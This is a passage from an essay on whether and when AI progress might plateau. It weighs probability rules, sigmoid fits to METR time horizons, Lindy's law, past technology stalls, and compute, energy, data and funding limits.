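These missed markers all but rule out a plateau at the level of 2025, but not one at the level of 2026 or 2029. A forecaster would be wrong to rule out every stall because the OECD's version failed. Hobbs and colleagues themselves pointed out that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then stop.

### From "possible" to "likely", and other shortcuts

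People can mistake "possible" for "likely" just because of the order in which they hear things. Landymore's *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* quoted both of Bengio's remarks, but put "clear possibility" directly under the headline and "unlikely scenario" near the end. Anyone who stopped reading halfway would have thought Bengio was pessimistic about AI progress.

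A long list of dangers has a similar effect. Carlini named about half a dozen things that could stop progress, and each sounds realistic. If six causes each have a 2% chance of producing a plateau, the chance that at least one does is at most 12%. Adding a seventh makes the story more vivid but raises the total by at most that cause's own probability. To argue that a plateau is likely, someone has to show that at least one cause is likely, or that there are a great many unlikely ones.

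The opposite mistake is to treat an unlikely outcome as impossible. The first key finding of the Government Office for Science is that AI capabilities "will continue to increase". That may well be the best single guess, but it rules out a stall that some of the OECD's experts considered plausible. If someone ignores twenty separate risks of 5% each, on average one of them will happen.

A third shortcut is to give every outcome an equal probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. Philosophers call this the principle of indifference. It works for a fair die, because the six faces are alike in every way that matters to the roll. For AI, the result depends on how the outcomes are listed. If the two outcomes are "stalls" and "doesn't stall", a stall gets 1/2. With the OECD's four scenarios, it gets 1/4. With Aaronson and Barak's five worlds, the nearest equivalent, AI-Fizzle, gets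 1/5. CFG's plateau gets 1/5 if we count scenarios, but only 1/10 if we count endings and include just the one in which progress stays flat. A stall gets no share under the British list, which doesn't include one.

None of these lists contains evidence about how often technologies stall. The writers divided up the future in whatever way suited their readers. Giving the OECD's scenarios equal probabilities would also ignore evidence, because the experts' expectations clustered in the two middle scenarios.

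Even odds also lead to contradictions. Suppose someone has no idea whether a plateau will begin before 2040, or whether one will begin by then and last until 2100. If they answer 50% to both questions, their answers imply that any plateau that begins before 2040 will last until 2100, which they probably don't believe. Past cases are a better starting point, and so is a rule such as Lindy's law, which at least uses the fact that AI has been improving for a long time.

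### Why a forecast should never be zero

Under Cromwell's rule, a forecaster should never give a factual claim a probability of exactly 0 or 1. The statistician Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. Philosophers discuss a similar principle, called regularity, that every possibility should get a probability above zero.

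The main argument for never giving a possibility zero probability is that doing so makes it impossible to learn from evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a credence, multiplies the old credence by a factor that depends on how well the claim predicted the new evidence, and zero times any factor is still zero. Someone who starts by giving a plateau no chance would still have to give it no chance after watching AI stand still for thirty years, while someone who starts at one in a million could raise their estimate.

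Scoring rules make the cost visible. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster receives

S = ln p

where p is the probability they gave to what actually happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, and everything else is negative. Suppose Ana gives permanent stagnation 1% and Ben gives it 0. If it doesn't happen, Ana scores ln 0.99, or about −0.01, and Ben scores 0. If it does happen, Ana scores ln 0.01, or about −4.6, and Ben scores minus infinity. By rounding 1% down to zero, Ben can gain a hundredth of a point and stands to lose more than any number of good forecasts could win back.

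The logarithmic score doesn't reward exaggerated caution either. If Ana believes the probability is 1%, reporting 1% gives an expected score of about −0.056. Reporting 10% to be safe would lower it to about −0.127.

The infinite penalty comes from this particular scoring rule. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, Ben would lose 1 point if stagnation happened, only slightly more than Ana's 0.98. A forecast of zero is therefore less risky under the Brier score, but someone who made one still couldn't learn from later evidence.

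Philosophers disagree about whether regularity can hold for every possibility. If a fair coin is tossed forever, it could land heads every time. The chance of n heads in a row is 1/2ⁿ, so the chance of an endless run is smaller than every positive real number. Some philosophers have proposed giving it an infinitesimal probability, which would be that small but still greater than zero. Timothy Williamson replied that the run from the second toss onward is just like the whole run, so both must have the same probability, x. But the whole run also requires heads on the first toss, so its probability is also x/2, which means x must be zero.

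"Never" is also an endless run. Suppose progress had a fixed 2% chance of resuming each year during a plateau. The chance that the plateau would last at least 60 years would be 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%. Over endless time that chance would shrink to zero, even though an endless plateau is possible in the same sense as an endless run of heads. Few people could be certain that the yearly chance would never fall, so even a literal "never" should usually get a probability above zero. The puzzle of a possible outcome with zero probability doesn't arise for the version of the question that ends in 2100.

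Cromwell's rule sets no minimum above zero. One in a billion satisfies it as well as one in three does.

### What one good year is worth

To get from "above zero" to a useful number, a forecaster needs evidence and a way of weighing it. Take someone who gives a 20% probability to a plateau that begins within the next two years. A year passes, and progress stays on trend. If a plateau was that close, it might well have begun already, so the chance of an on-trend year was perhaps 0.5. If no plateau was close, the chance was higher, say 0.9, because progress sometimes falls below trend for ordinary reasons. Bayes' rule gives

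P(plateau soon | good year) = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.10 / 0.82 ≈ 0.12

The credence drops from 20% to about 12%. That is a real change, but far from a refutation.

The size of the drop depends on the two likelihoods, 0.5 and 0.9, which are matters of judgment. A pessimist who thinks a plateau would show up only at the end of the two years might replace 0.5 with 0.8 and end at 18%. Someone who thinks there would be clear signs well before a plateau might choose 0.2 and end at 5%. People who watch the same year of progress can therefore reach different conclusions without making an arithmetic error.

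Forecasters can also disagree about whether 2026 was on trend. By METR's measure, it was well above trend. Cotra calculated in January that the trend since 2019 implied a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year, and guessed 24 because progress seemed to be speeding up. The figure reported in November was about a work week. Naam, who trusts OpenAI's data on its own staff's work more than METR's tests, sees much slower growth. A forecaster who agrees with Naam has less reason to lower their probability of a plateau.

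The same evidence says much less about a plateau that begins later, at a higher level of capability. If progress is going to stop in 2045, the chance of an on-trend 2026 is about the same as if it is never going to stop. Bayes' rule can't separate two claims that predicted the evidence equally well. To see the effect, split the remaining 80% into a later plateau and no plateau before 2100:

| Claim | Before | Chance of a good year | After |
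|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau begins within two years | 20% | 0.5 | 12% |
| Plateau begins later and higher | 30% | 0.9 | 33% |
| No plateau before 2100 | 50% | 0.9 | 55% |

The later plateau has become more probable because it has gained some of the probability that the early one lost. The total probability of a plateau before 2100 has fallen only from 50% to 45%. We learn almost nothing from a year of progress about how long a plateau would last once it began.

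### Who has to prove what?

David Bader, a data scientist whom Milmo interviewed, compared scaling up today's models to "trying to reach the moon by building taller ladders". Ten months earlier, Carlini had examined almost the same comparison, with towers and balloons, and pointed out that physical laws explain why a tower can't reach the Moon, but nobody knows of a law that stops language models at a particular level. The comparison therefore assumes the limit it is meant to illustrate. Carlini still expected some fundamental obstacle to get in the way of exponential growth, but admitted having no idea what it would be.

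Carlini wasn't sure which side had the burden of proof. Someone who promises a machine that can do everything better than a human should normally have to show that it can exist. But if a trend has held through a millionfold increase, perhaps the person who says it will fail within the next thousandfold increase should explain why.

A forecaster can report a probability such as 12%, so they don't need the burden of proof that courts use to reach a verdict when the evidence is poor. But any number needs reasons, and which side has more to explain depends on the date in the question. For the next year or two, the trend is evidence for further progress, and anyone who predicts a stop has to say what will cause it. For 2100, the trend is little evidence for either side. Hobbs and colleagues report that the computation used to train frontier models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010.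 At that rate it would grow by another 44 orders of magnitude by the end of the century, which nobody should expect. Someone who is confident that progress will last that long needs a different argument, for example that better ideas can replace more computation.

Anyone who says permanent stagnation is likely also has to explain why nothing would restart progress for decades. Neither Bengio nor Carlini tried to explain this.

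## Can past trends and other technologies tell us when progress will end?

Even a forecaster who distrusts every theory of AI progress can look at the trend so far and at what happened to other technologies. People who expect AI to slow down often say that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids. This is true, because nothing can grow exponentially forever in a finite world, but we can't use it to predict when AI progress will level off. The timing matters because a plateau in 2027 would have very different consequences from one in 2060.

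### Why the start of a sigmoid looks exponential

The simplest sigmoid is the logistic curve,

h(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − m)))

where K is the ceiling, r sets how fast the curve rises, and m is the inflection point, when growth stops speeding up and starts to slow down. At the inflection point the curve has reached exactly half of its ceiling.

Long before m, the exponential term under the line is much larger than 1, so the formula is almost the same as

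h(t) ≈ K · exp(r(t − m))

which is an ordinary exponential. The logistic curve lies below this exponential by the fraction h/K. When h is at 1% of its ceiling, the curve is only 1% lower than the exponential. At the inflection point it is 50% lower.

Measurements of AI are too rough to reveal a gap of 1%. According to METR (2026), the choice of tasks alone often makes a time horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Averaging over many models reduces random error, but not errors they all share.

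Suppose the time horizon is 40 hours and doubles every four months. If the ceiling is 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work, the inflection point is a little over two years away. If the ceiling is a thousand times higher, the inflection point is about five and a half years away. The two curves would have differed by no more than about 1% up to now. Early data constrain only the combination K · exp(−rm), where K is the ceiling, r is the growth rate and m is the time of the inflection point, so a higher ceiling with a later inflection point fits them just as well.

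METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives a similar reason for not fitting a logistic curve. With data only from the left side of the curve, small differences can produce "wildly different asymptotes" (ceilings).

### A flattening curve from February 2026

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They used 15 models that were the best of their time, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and chose the curve with the smallest mean squared error (the average squared difference between the curve and the data). Its inflection point was June 6, 2025, eight months before they wrote the paper. Its error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

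An inflection point that early implies a low ceiling, because a logistic curve is at half its ceiling when it reaches its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months later and had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so a curve that passes near that value can't rise much above four and a half hours.

METR had already measured a model at about that level. In December 2025 it added Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15. METR (2026) gave its horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to more than 20. On February 20, eleven days after the preprint's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6. After correcting a mistake in its curve fitting, METR put that model's horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, wrote that new models from OpenAI and Anthropic had come out on the same day as the paper and effectively debunked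 it "in real time".

The figure for Opus 4.6 is uncertain. It would have been 7 hours 11 minutes if METR had used only its private tasks. Errors in the estimated task lengths might also have inflated it, and METR couldn't rule out that correcting them would cut it by as much as 60%. But a 60% cut would still leave 4.8 hours, slightly above the implied ceiling.

The way Ge and colleagues measured errors explains much of the result. They used errors in the horizon itself, while METR uses errors in its logarithm. Fithian gives GPT-4's horizon as 4 minutes. With Ge and colleagues' method, missing that by a factor of two counts as much as missing GPT-5's horizon by 3%, so the most recent models almost entirely determine the curve. Their logistic curve also has one more adjustable parameter than METR's exponential (three instead of two), which makes it easier to fit the same data closely.

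Ge and colleagues acknowledged both problems. They said they were not trying to make a rigorous forecast, and that continued exponential growth was also plausible. The version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, had a less cautious title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

### When one sigmoid replaces another

The same paper has a second model, which is more interesting because it includes a cause. It splits the time horizon into two parts:

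h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

Here b is the ability of the base model, which comes mostly from its size and training data, and r is what it gains from training to reason step by step. The two γs are constants, and b and r each follow their own logistic curve. When Ge and colleagues fitted this model, the inflection point was in November 2024 for b and June 2026 for r. In their account, base models were levelling off just as reasoning became the main source of progress, and the combination looked like one long exponential.

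They also proved a theorem about a simplified version, in which ability is the product of k logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially before the first inflection point, more and more slowly between the first and the last, and hardly at all afterwards. In this version the percentage growth rate can only fall, because each component contributes less growth as it nears its ceiling. But *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from February 2026, puts growth in METR's time horizon at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. A new component that switches on partway through, as reasoning does in the fitted model, could explain the jump.

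Ge and colleagues' second projection stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened. By November, the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, so this forecast has failed too, at least for the kind of task METR measures. The underlying claim, that progress will plateau without another breakthrough as large as reasoning, is harder to test. If progress continues, someone can always call a recent improvement the breakthrough. Testing the claim would require defining in advance what counts as one.

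*METR Time Horizons* made a forecast that is easier to check. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets and could no longer expand faster than the rest. In November 2026, Faisal reported that growth was still about tenfold a year, so the slowdown hadn't appeared in that measure by then, but the forecast also covers 2027.

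Testing curves on data they weren't fitted to is a better way to choose between them than comparing how closely each fits the past. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, did this with several candidate curves and four measures of capability. Three of the four measures, including METR's horizon, showed strong evidence that progress had sped up, apparently because of reasoning models. This is good evidence that growth wasn't slowing when Epoch did the analysis, but the test can't detect a ceiling that no model had come near.

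Saturation can flatten METR's curve too. In March 2026, none of METR's tasks was longer than 30 hours, and in May it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

### Other ends that people called too early

The essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Alexander, 2026) lists the Pennsylvania curve first in its "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall of Fame", followed by two older cases. In one, the United Nations repeatedly forecast that the decline in birth rates was about to slow in countries where they were falling steadily, but the decline continued. Birth rates can't fall below zero, so forecasters who predict a slowdown every year must eventually be right. South Korea's birth rate may have levelled off in 2025, but Chile's and Colombia's were still falling when Alexander wrote.

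The other case is solar power. The International Energy Agency's yearly *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly predicted that new installations would level off after a record year, but deployment kept growing at about the same rate.

A list of famous examples of one kind of mistake can't show how common that mistake is. People also make the opposite mistake of expecting progress that doesn't come. Around 2000, Intel expected its processors to reach 10 gigahertz within about a decade, but two decades later they still hadn't. To find out which mistake is more common, someone would have to collect forecasts without knowing how they turned out.

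### How long should an unexplained trend last?

Alexander thinks the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand what drives it. Someone who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can catch it can forecast when an epidemic will peak. For a process that nobody understands, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, which predicts that something will last about as long again as it already has. For example, a geyser that last erupted ten minutes ago is quite likely to erupt within the hour, but if it last erupted 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour would be an astonishing coincidence.

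The simplest derivation supposes that a process will last T years in total, and that you come across it at a random moment, when it is t years old. The fraction of its life that has passed, t/T, is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The process will last at least s more years only if T is at least t + s, and so only if t/T is at most t/(t + s). Therefore

P(at least s more years) = t / (t + s)

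This is the simplest case of a Pareto distribution, a family in which very long lifetimes are rare but not negligible.

Many people date the current era of AI progress from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that the trend lasts at least two more years is then 7/9, or 78%, so the chance that it ends sooner is 22%, as Alexander calculated. The chance that it lasts the 74 years to 2100 is 7/81, or just under 9%, so the chance that it ends by then is about 91%.

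The trend has a 50% chance of lasting at least another seven years, because t/(t + s) is one half when s equals t. Seven years is therefore the median remaining duration, though Alexander writes that the trend should last that much longer "on average". The mean is infinite, because a few extremely long-lived trends raise it without limit.

Under Lindy's law, a trend also becomes less likely to end in any given year as it ages. A trend that is seven years old today has a one in eight chance of ending in the next year. If it is still going in 2036, its chance of ending in the following year will be one in 18.

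Laplace's rule of succession, a much older formula, gives almost the same numbers. If an experiment has succeeded k times in n trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace derived the rule of succession by treating every possible success rate as equally likely beforehand. We can count each year as a trial and the end of the trend as a "success". After seven years without a success, the chance that the trend ends is 1/9 in the next year, 20% within two years and 90% by 2100. The two methods agree because they start from similar assumptions about how little we know, so their agreement doesn't make either of them more reliable.

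### The end of a trend is not the end of progress

The 91% is the chance that the present trend will change this century. Even a slowdown would count as a change, so the figure is not the chance that AI will stop improving.

A trend can also end because progress speeds up. The time horizon doubled about every seven months until around 2024, when the doubling time fell to about four months. To infer anything about permanent stagnation from the 91%, we would need to know how often a trend ends in a plateau and how often a plateau lasts.

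The change in 2024 also raises an objection to the rule, which is that nobody knows when to start counting. The answer depends heavily on the date:

| Trend | Age in 2026 | End within two years | End by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster growth since 2024 | 3 years | 40% | 96% |
| The era that began with GPT-2 in 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 91% |
| Deep learning since 2012 | 14 years | 13% | 84% |
| AI research since 1956 | 70 years | 3% | 51% |

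One can reply that the four rows give the chances of different events. A three-year-old pace of growth is more fragile than a 70-year-old research field, so it should have a higher chance of ending soon. That defends the rule, but it also means that a forecaster has to choose the trend that matches the question. For permanent stagnation, the last row is a closer match than the second, since the field would have to stop producing better systems altogether. Even so, its 51% is only the chance of a stop and doesn't account for a possible restart.

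Another objection is that the formula assumes a particular distribution. A more general Pareto form raises t/(t + s) to some power. The chance that the seven-year trend ends within two years is 40% if the power is 2 and 12% if it is one half. Alexander uses the simplest form and admits to not knowing what a Pareto distribution means for AI.

*Predicting future duration from present age* (2008) shows that the formula used in the simplest form, which it calls Gott's rule after the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, follows from a prior with no built-in time scale. Under one such prior, a lifetime is as likely to fall between one and ten years as between ten and a hundred, or between a thousand and ten thousand. The paper finds an error in the usual derivation but derives the same rule from a different prior that also has no time scale. That assumption may suit an object we know little about better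 than it suits AI, where a chip factory takes years to build and investors want their money back within about a decade.

We also don't come across trends at random moments. People notice a trend once it has become large, which could be late in its life. If people only ask how long a trend will last during the second half of its life, the chance that a seven-year-old trend ends within two years rises from 22% to 44%, and it can't last more than another seven years. A defender of Lindy's law could answer that people were already arguing about how long AI progress would last in 2020, when the trend was a year old, and that it could still be in the first tenth of its life. We can't tell from the trend's age which of these is true.

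The last objection, that anyone who knows what drives a process should use that knowledge, is the most important because Alexander agrees with it. For example, Laplace applied the rule of succession to the sunrise, assuming that the sun had risen every day for about 5,000 years. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the resulting chance that it won't rise tomorrow as 1 in 1,826,215. An astronomer would rightly ignore the rule and put the chance far lower. We know some of the causes of AI progress, such as how fast companies can build data centres, but hardly understand others, such as why larger models keep getting better. Lindy's law is best used as a starting estimate, adjusted up or down for each known cause.

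### Seven stalls in other technologies

Another way to estimate the chance of a long stop is to look at technologies that have already stalled.

| Technology | What stopped | Main causes | How long | Has it resumed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed Moon landings | All landings, in 1972 | Political goal achieved, budget cut | 54 years | No |
| Airspeed record | Gains in top speed, in 1976 | Little demand for anything faster | 50 years | No |
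| Supersonic passenger flight | All services, in 2003 | Cost, noise, few passengers | 23 years | No |
| Processor clock speed | Rapid growth, around 2004 | Heat | 22 years | No |
| Nuclear power | Growth in world output, in 2006 | Cost, accidents, public opposition | 18 years | Barely |
| AI, first winter | Much of the funding, around 1974 | Unfulfilled promises | About 6 years | Yes |
| AI, second winter | Much of the funding, around 1987 | Disappointing commercial systems | Roughly a decade | Yes |

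Alexander describes the airspeed record as the work of three or four generations of technology, including propellers, turbojets and ramjets. Each improved until it reached its limits, and then a better one replaced it. The last reached about 3,500 km/h, and no country or company had enough reason to pay for a successor. Higher speeds were physically possible. In 1967 the X-15, an experimental rocket plane launched from a bomber, flew at more than 7,000 km/h, though it didn't count towards the record for ordinary jet aircraft.

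The Moon landings and supersonic passenger flight ended because nobody was willing to keep paying for them, although engineers knew how to continue. The United States landed people on the Moon six times in three and a half years to win a race with the Soviet Union. Once it had won, it had no customer for further landings. Concorde flew passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976, but it burned a great deal of fuel, and the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise. A fatal crash in 2000 and a slump in air travel after the attacks of September 2001 ended what had always been a small business.

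Clock speed, the number of basic steps a processor takes per second, is the only case in the table that physics stopped. Intel's fastest chips went from 16 megahertz in 1985 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, more than a 200-fold rise. For most of that time, engineers could lower the voltage whenever they made transistors smaller, which kept the heat under control. Then transistors became so small that they leaked current, the voltage could hardly fall any further, and faster chips would have overheated. Twenty years later the top speed was 6.2 gigahertz. But computers kept getting more powerful, because designers put many processors on one chip and moved heavy calculations to graphics processors, which now train AI models. A forecaster would therefore have seen two decades of near-stagnation if they measured progress by clock speed, but not if they measured it by calculations per second.

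Nuclear power stalled more gradually. Reactor construction starts peaked in the 1970s, then fell as costs rose, demand for electricity grew less than expected, and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl turned many people against the technology. Existing plants kept raising world output until 2006, but output fell after the Fukushima accident in 2011. In 2024 it finally passed the 2006 record, largely because of new reactors in China. Engineers kept improving reactor designs throughout, so only the use of nuclear power plateaued.

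The two AI winters, periods when funding and interest collapsed, are the most obvious precedents, but they were not clearly plateaus either. The first followed a damning report to the British government in 1973 and cuts by the American military, which had paid for much of the research. The second began when the market for specialised AI computers collapsed and companies found that expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, cost too much to maintain. Research continued on a smaller scale. In 1989, two years into the second winter, a team at Bell Labs trained a neural network to read handwritten postcodes, and today's systems descend from such work. The winters show that AI can lose its funding for years, but they are poor evidence that the best systems stop improving when that happens.

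### The base rate depends on the class

Four of the seven stalls haven't ended. Using Laplace's rule to turn small counts into estimates gives very different answers for different reference classes:

| Reference class | Still stalled | Estimate for the next case |
|---|---|---|
| All seven stalls | 4 of 7 | 56% |
| Stalls in AI | 0 of 2 | 25% |
| Stalls for want of a paying customer | 3 of 3 | 80% |

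The third class contains airspeed, Moon landings and supersonic flight. Forecasters who think AI resembles those projects, with a few rich sponsors who could lose interest, will expect a stall to last. Those who think it is more like computing, where many buyers want more of the same thing, will point to how quickly designers found another route when clock speeds stalled. To choose a reference class, a forecaster still has to judge what drives AI progress.

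The table includes only technologies that stalled, so its percentages can help estimate how long a stall lasts once it has begun, but not the chance that AI will stall. To estimate how often technologies stall, we would need a list of technologies chosen without looking at whether they had stalled. The seven stalls here would give a base rate of 35% if they came from a list of 20 technologies, but only 3.5% if they came from a list of 200.

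A technology that is still stalled may also recover later. A plateau that began in 2040 would have to last 60 years to reach 2100, and none of the seven has lasted that long. The longest is the gap since the last crewed Moon landing, at 54 years. Lindy's law would give that gap a 90% chance of lasting another six years, since 54/60 is 0.9. But the United States and China both plan to land people on the Moon within those six years, and a forecaster should give far more weight to how those programmes are going than to the 90%.

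### Davidson's semi-informative priors

In 2021 the researcher Tom Davidson turned this kind of reasoning into a formal method for forecasting AGI, called semi-informative priors. As *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* explains, the method starts from Laplace's rule and varies it. The forecaster chooses what counts as an attempt to build AGI and how likely the first attempt was to succeed. If that first-trial probability is f, and n attempts have failed, the simplest version gives the next attempt a chance of

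1 / (1/f + n)

With f = 1/2, this is Laplace's rule, which implies that AI researchers had an even chance of building AGI in their first year. That is absurd for such an ambitious project, and a smaller f avoids the problem. A forecaster can choose f by looking at how often people have achieved other ambitious technological goals, so the formula still depends on a reference class.

The result also depends on what counts as an attempt. If each calendar year is one attempt, a year of heavy spending counts no more than a year in an AI winter. If attempts depend on the amount of computation researchers use, recent years contain many more of them. Davidson's central estimates put AGI around the middle of this century under the basic assumptions, but as early as the 2030s when he accounted for the rapid growth in computation. Both were generally later than the forecasts of people who modelled how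 AI progress works. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats the method mainly as a check on those models, which may all share the same mistakes.

Davidson was forecasting AGI, and a century without AGI need not be a century of stagnation, since AI could improve slowly the whole time. But we can use the same formula for a plateau. Suppose each year since 2012 was a trial in which a plateau could have begun, and none did. That makes 14 trials, with 74 more to come before 2100:

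| Assumed chance of a plateau in the first year | Chance in the next year | Chance of at least one by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 6% | 83% |
| 1 in 50 | 1.6% | 54% |
| 1 in 300 | 0.3% | 19% |

All three rows use the same 14 years of progress, so their results differ only because of the first column, whose values can't be derived from any data on AI. Training computation has roughly quadrupled each year, so counting each doubling as a trial would give about 28 trials over those 14 years and change the results again. The number of future trials would then depend on how long developers can keep doubling training computation.

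## Which technical and economic limits could stop the frontier?

Developers can keep doubling training computation only while they have enough chips, electricity, useful training data and funding. They also need new ideas, which get more out of each chip. A shortage of any of these five inputs could slow AI progress, but it could stop progress only if no other input could make up for the shortage.

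Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, written in 2025 for Google DeepMind, gives the fullest public estimates. Epoch assumed that recent trends would continue unless something obvious stopped them, looked for obstacles to each trend, and found no compelling one before 2030. The growth rates below are Epoch's, except the one for ideas, which restates the finding that the computation needed for a given result halved every eight months from 2012 to 2023.

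| Input | Growth per year | Estimated limit | Possible substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips (total capacity) | 2.3x | None found before 2030 | Better algorithms |
| Electricity for frontier AI | 2.1x | None found before 2030 | More efficient chips |
| Training data | 2.7x | Human text may run out by 2030 | Images, video, data made by models |
| Money (revenue of AI labs) | 3x | Depends on customers and investors | None for long |
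| Ideas (algorithmic efficiency) | 2.8x | Unknown | More computation, AI researchers |

A gloomier assessment came out in November 2026 from AI100, a long-running study based at Stanford that asks a panel of experts every five years where AI stands. Constantin reports in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (2026) that the panel of 12 concluded that scaling is running short of new, high-quality data and that computation for frontier models costs too much. These are limits on one method, and the panel expects the next phase of progress to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason.

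### Chips and electricity

Epoch estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown 4 to 5x a year since 2010, while the total capacity of leading AI chips has grown 2.3x a year. Training runs can grow faster than the chip supply because one frontier run uses only about 2.5% of the world's capacity while it is under way.

At these rates, that share roughly doubles every year and would reach 100% around 2031. The limit would come sooner, because no company owns all the chips and every company needs some of them to serve customers. If no one can devote more than a fifth of the world's capacity to a single run, training runs will hit that limit around 2028. After that, they could grow only as fast as the chip supply, unless developers let them run for longer.

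Becker (2025), who works at METR, asked in *Long Tasks and Experienced Open Source Dev Productivity* how much a slowdown at that time would delay the first AI that can do a month-long task, if capability grows in proportion to computation. A work month is about 167 hours, a little over two doublings from the horizon of about 40 hours reported in November 2026. If the recent doubling time of 3.6 months holds, models will reach a one-month horizon in mid-2027, before the slowdown starts.

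At least until 2030, local shortages of electricity are a bigger problem for AI than the world's total supply. Epoch expects AI data centres to use between 1.2% and a little over 2% of the world's electricity by then, similar to its estimate for electric vehicles. But a single training run will need gigawatts, close to the average demand of a large city, and few places have that much to spare. Companies can spread a run over several sites, but they still have to find towns that will accept data centres. Constantin reports that American voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. A company that loses a vote can build elsewhere, so these votes mostly cause delays and extra expense.

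The trend can't continue indefinitely. Epoch estimates that AI's total electricity use is growing 1.6x a year. At that rate, AI would go from using 1.2% of the world's electricity in 2030 to using all of it by about 2039, if the supply stayed the same size. Long before then, growth in AI's electricity use would have to slow to roughly the pace at which people build power stations. Computation could still grow 40% a year on a fixed supply of electricity if chips kept getting more efficient at the recent rate, but nobody knows how long engineers can keep that up.

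### Data, and how models make their own

Epoch and the AI100 panel agree that good human writing is getting scarce, but they differ over how much that matters. Epoch thinks developers can make up for the shortage with images, video and synthetic data, which AI models produce.

The most useful synthetic data consists of a model's own attempts at problems with checkable answers. Reinforcement learning uses these attempts to improve the model. Developers can therefore use extra computation to generate training data, and they need much less new material from people. This method produced reasoning models. Epoch AI found that these models brought a one-off jump in performance and also improve roughly two to three times as fast as other models.

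Mathematics is the best example of the substitute working. Epoch's *AI in 2030* gave proving a substantial new theorem without help as an example of a task on which larger models had shown little improvement. About a year later, OpenAI's models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a machine-checked proof. Epoch had called its projections a minimum and said that algorithmic breakthroughs are hard to predict, and this one exceeded that minimum.

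The substitute works much less well when software can't check the answers, so a data shortage could limit some abilities but not others. Frontier AI might keep getting better at mathematics and programming for years after its judgment stopped improving.

### What more reinforcement learning would cost

Turning computation into data also takes more and more computation for each further gain. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated how much in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), using charts that OpenAI had published for its first reasoning models. A model can do better on a test if it has had more reinforcement learning or if it thinks for longer about each question. Ord found that a gain which took 100 times as much thinking took about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. In general, reinforcement learning needed twice as many tenfold increases to produce the same gain.

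Ord then combined this with other researchers' estimates that a hundredfold increase in ordinary training, roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next, helps about as much as a thousandfold increase in thinking. To get the same benefit from reinforcement learning alone, a developer would need to increase it a millionfold (a thousand times a thousand).

Early increases in reinforcement learning were cheap only because developers started from so little. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as the rest of training, multiplying it by ten raises the total cost by 9%. Multiplying it by ten again raises the total by another 82%, and a third time makes the total five and a half times as large. Ord thought at least one developer was already facing that third increase.

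If Ord is right, progress from this source would slow but not stop. If computation keeps growing 4.5x a year, a hundredfold increase takes about three years and a millionfold increase about nine, so a developer who relied on reinforcement learning alone would take three times as long to make each GPT-sized step.

The slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* predicted on similar grounds had not appeared by November 2026. One possible reason is that Ord's calculation assumes the training method stays the same. OpenAI's early charts describe how the first reasoning models learned, and developers have had two years to find cheaper ways of doing the same thing. They may also have paid the higher price. Outsiders can't easily tell which happened, but the difference matters because a better method can last, while someone will eventually refuse to pay if costs keep rising.

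### Money, and Erdil's case for a long wait

AI labs need money to buy the other inputs. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) puts American investment in AI at $286 billion in 2025. Epoch expects the chips and buildings for the largest training run of 2030 to cost about $200 billion, close to 1% of annual American GDP. Epoch thinks investors could justify spending that much if AI labs' revenue kept tripling each year.

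AI investment can't keep tripling every year much beyond 2030. If it tripled annually from its 2025 level, it would reach about $23 trillion in 2029, roughly three-quarters of the American economy's output. So spending growth will almost certainly slow within a few years. Whether investors slow down gradually or panic depends partly on the returns from AI products, which the AI100 panel considers too low so far.

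Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch, used this kind of arithmetic to argue for long timelines. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he estimated that AI would take about 20 years to automate all work that people can do remotely, with a 30% chance that it would do so within ten. Many people in the field expected it much sooner.

Erdil thought revenue was a better guide than benchmarks, because nobody knows what benchmark score corresponds to doing a whole job. All remote work in the world earns perhaps $20 trillion a year. If the revenue of Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, kept growing exponentially, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 it had grown by about the same amount each quarter, and at that pace it would take centuries. Erdil chose a path between the two, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% with every doubling. Seven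 doublings take seven years at a steady one a year, but 26 years if growth slows by 30% after each one.

The precedent was the internet industry, whose combined revenue doubled every year from 1990 to 2000, then grew about a tenth as fast after the dot-com crash. Adjusted for inflation, it has doubled at most twice since.

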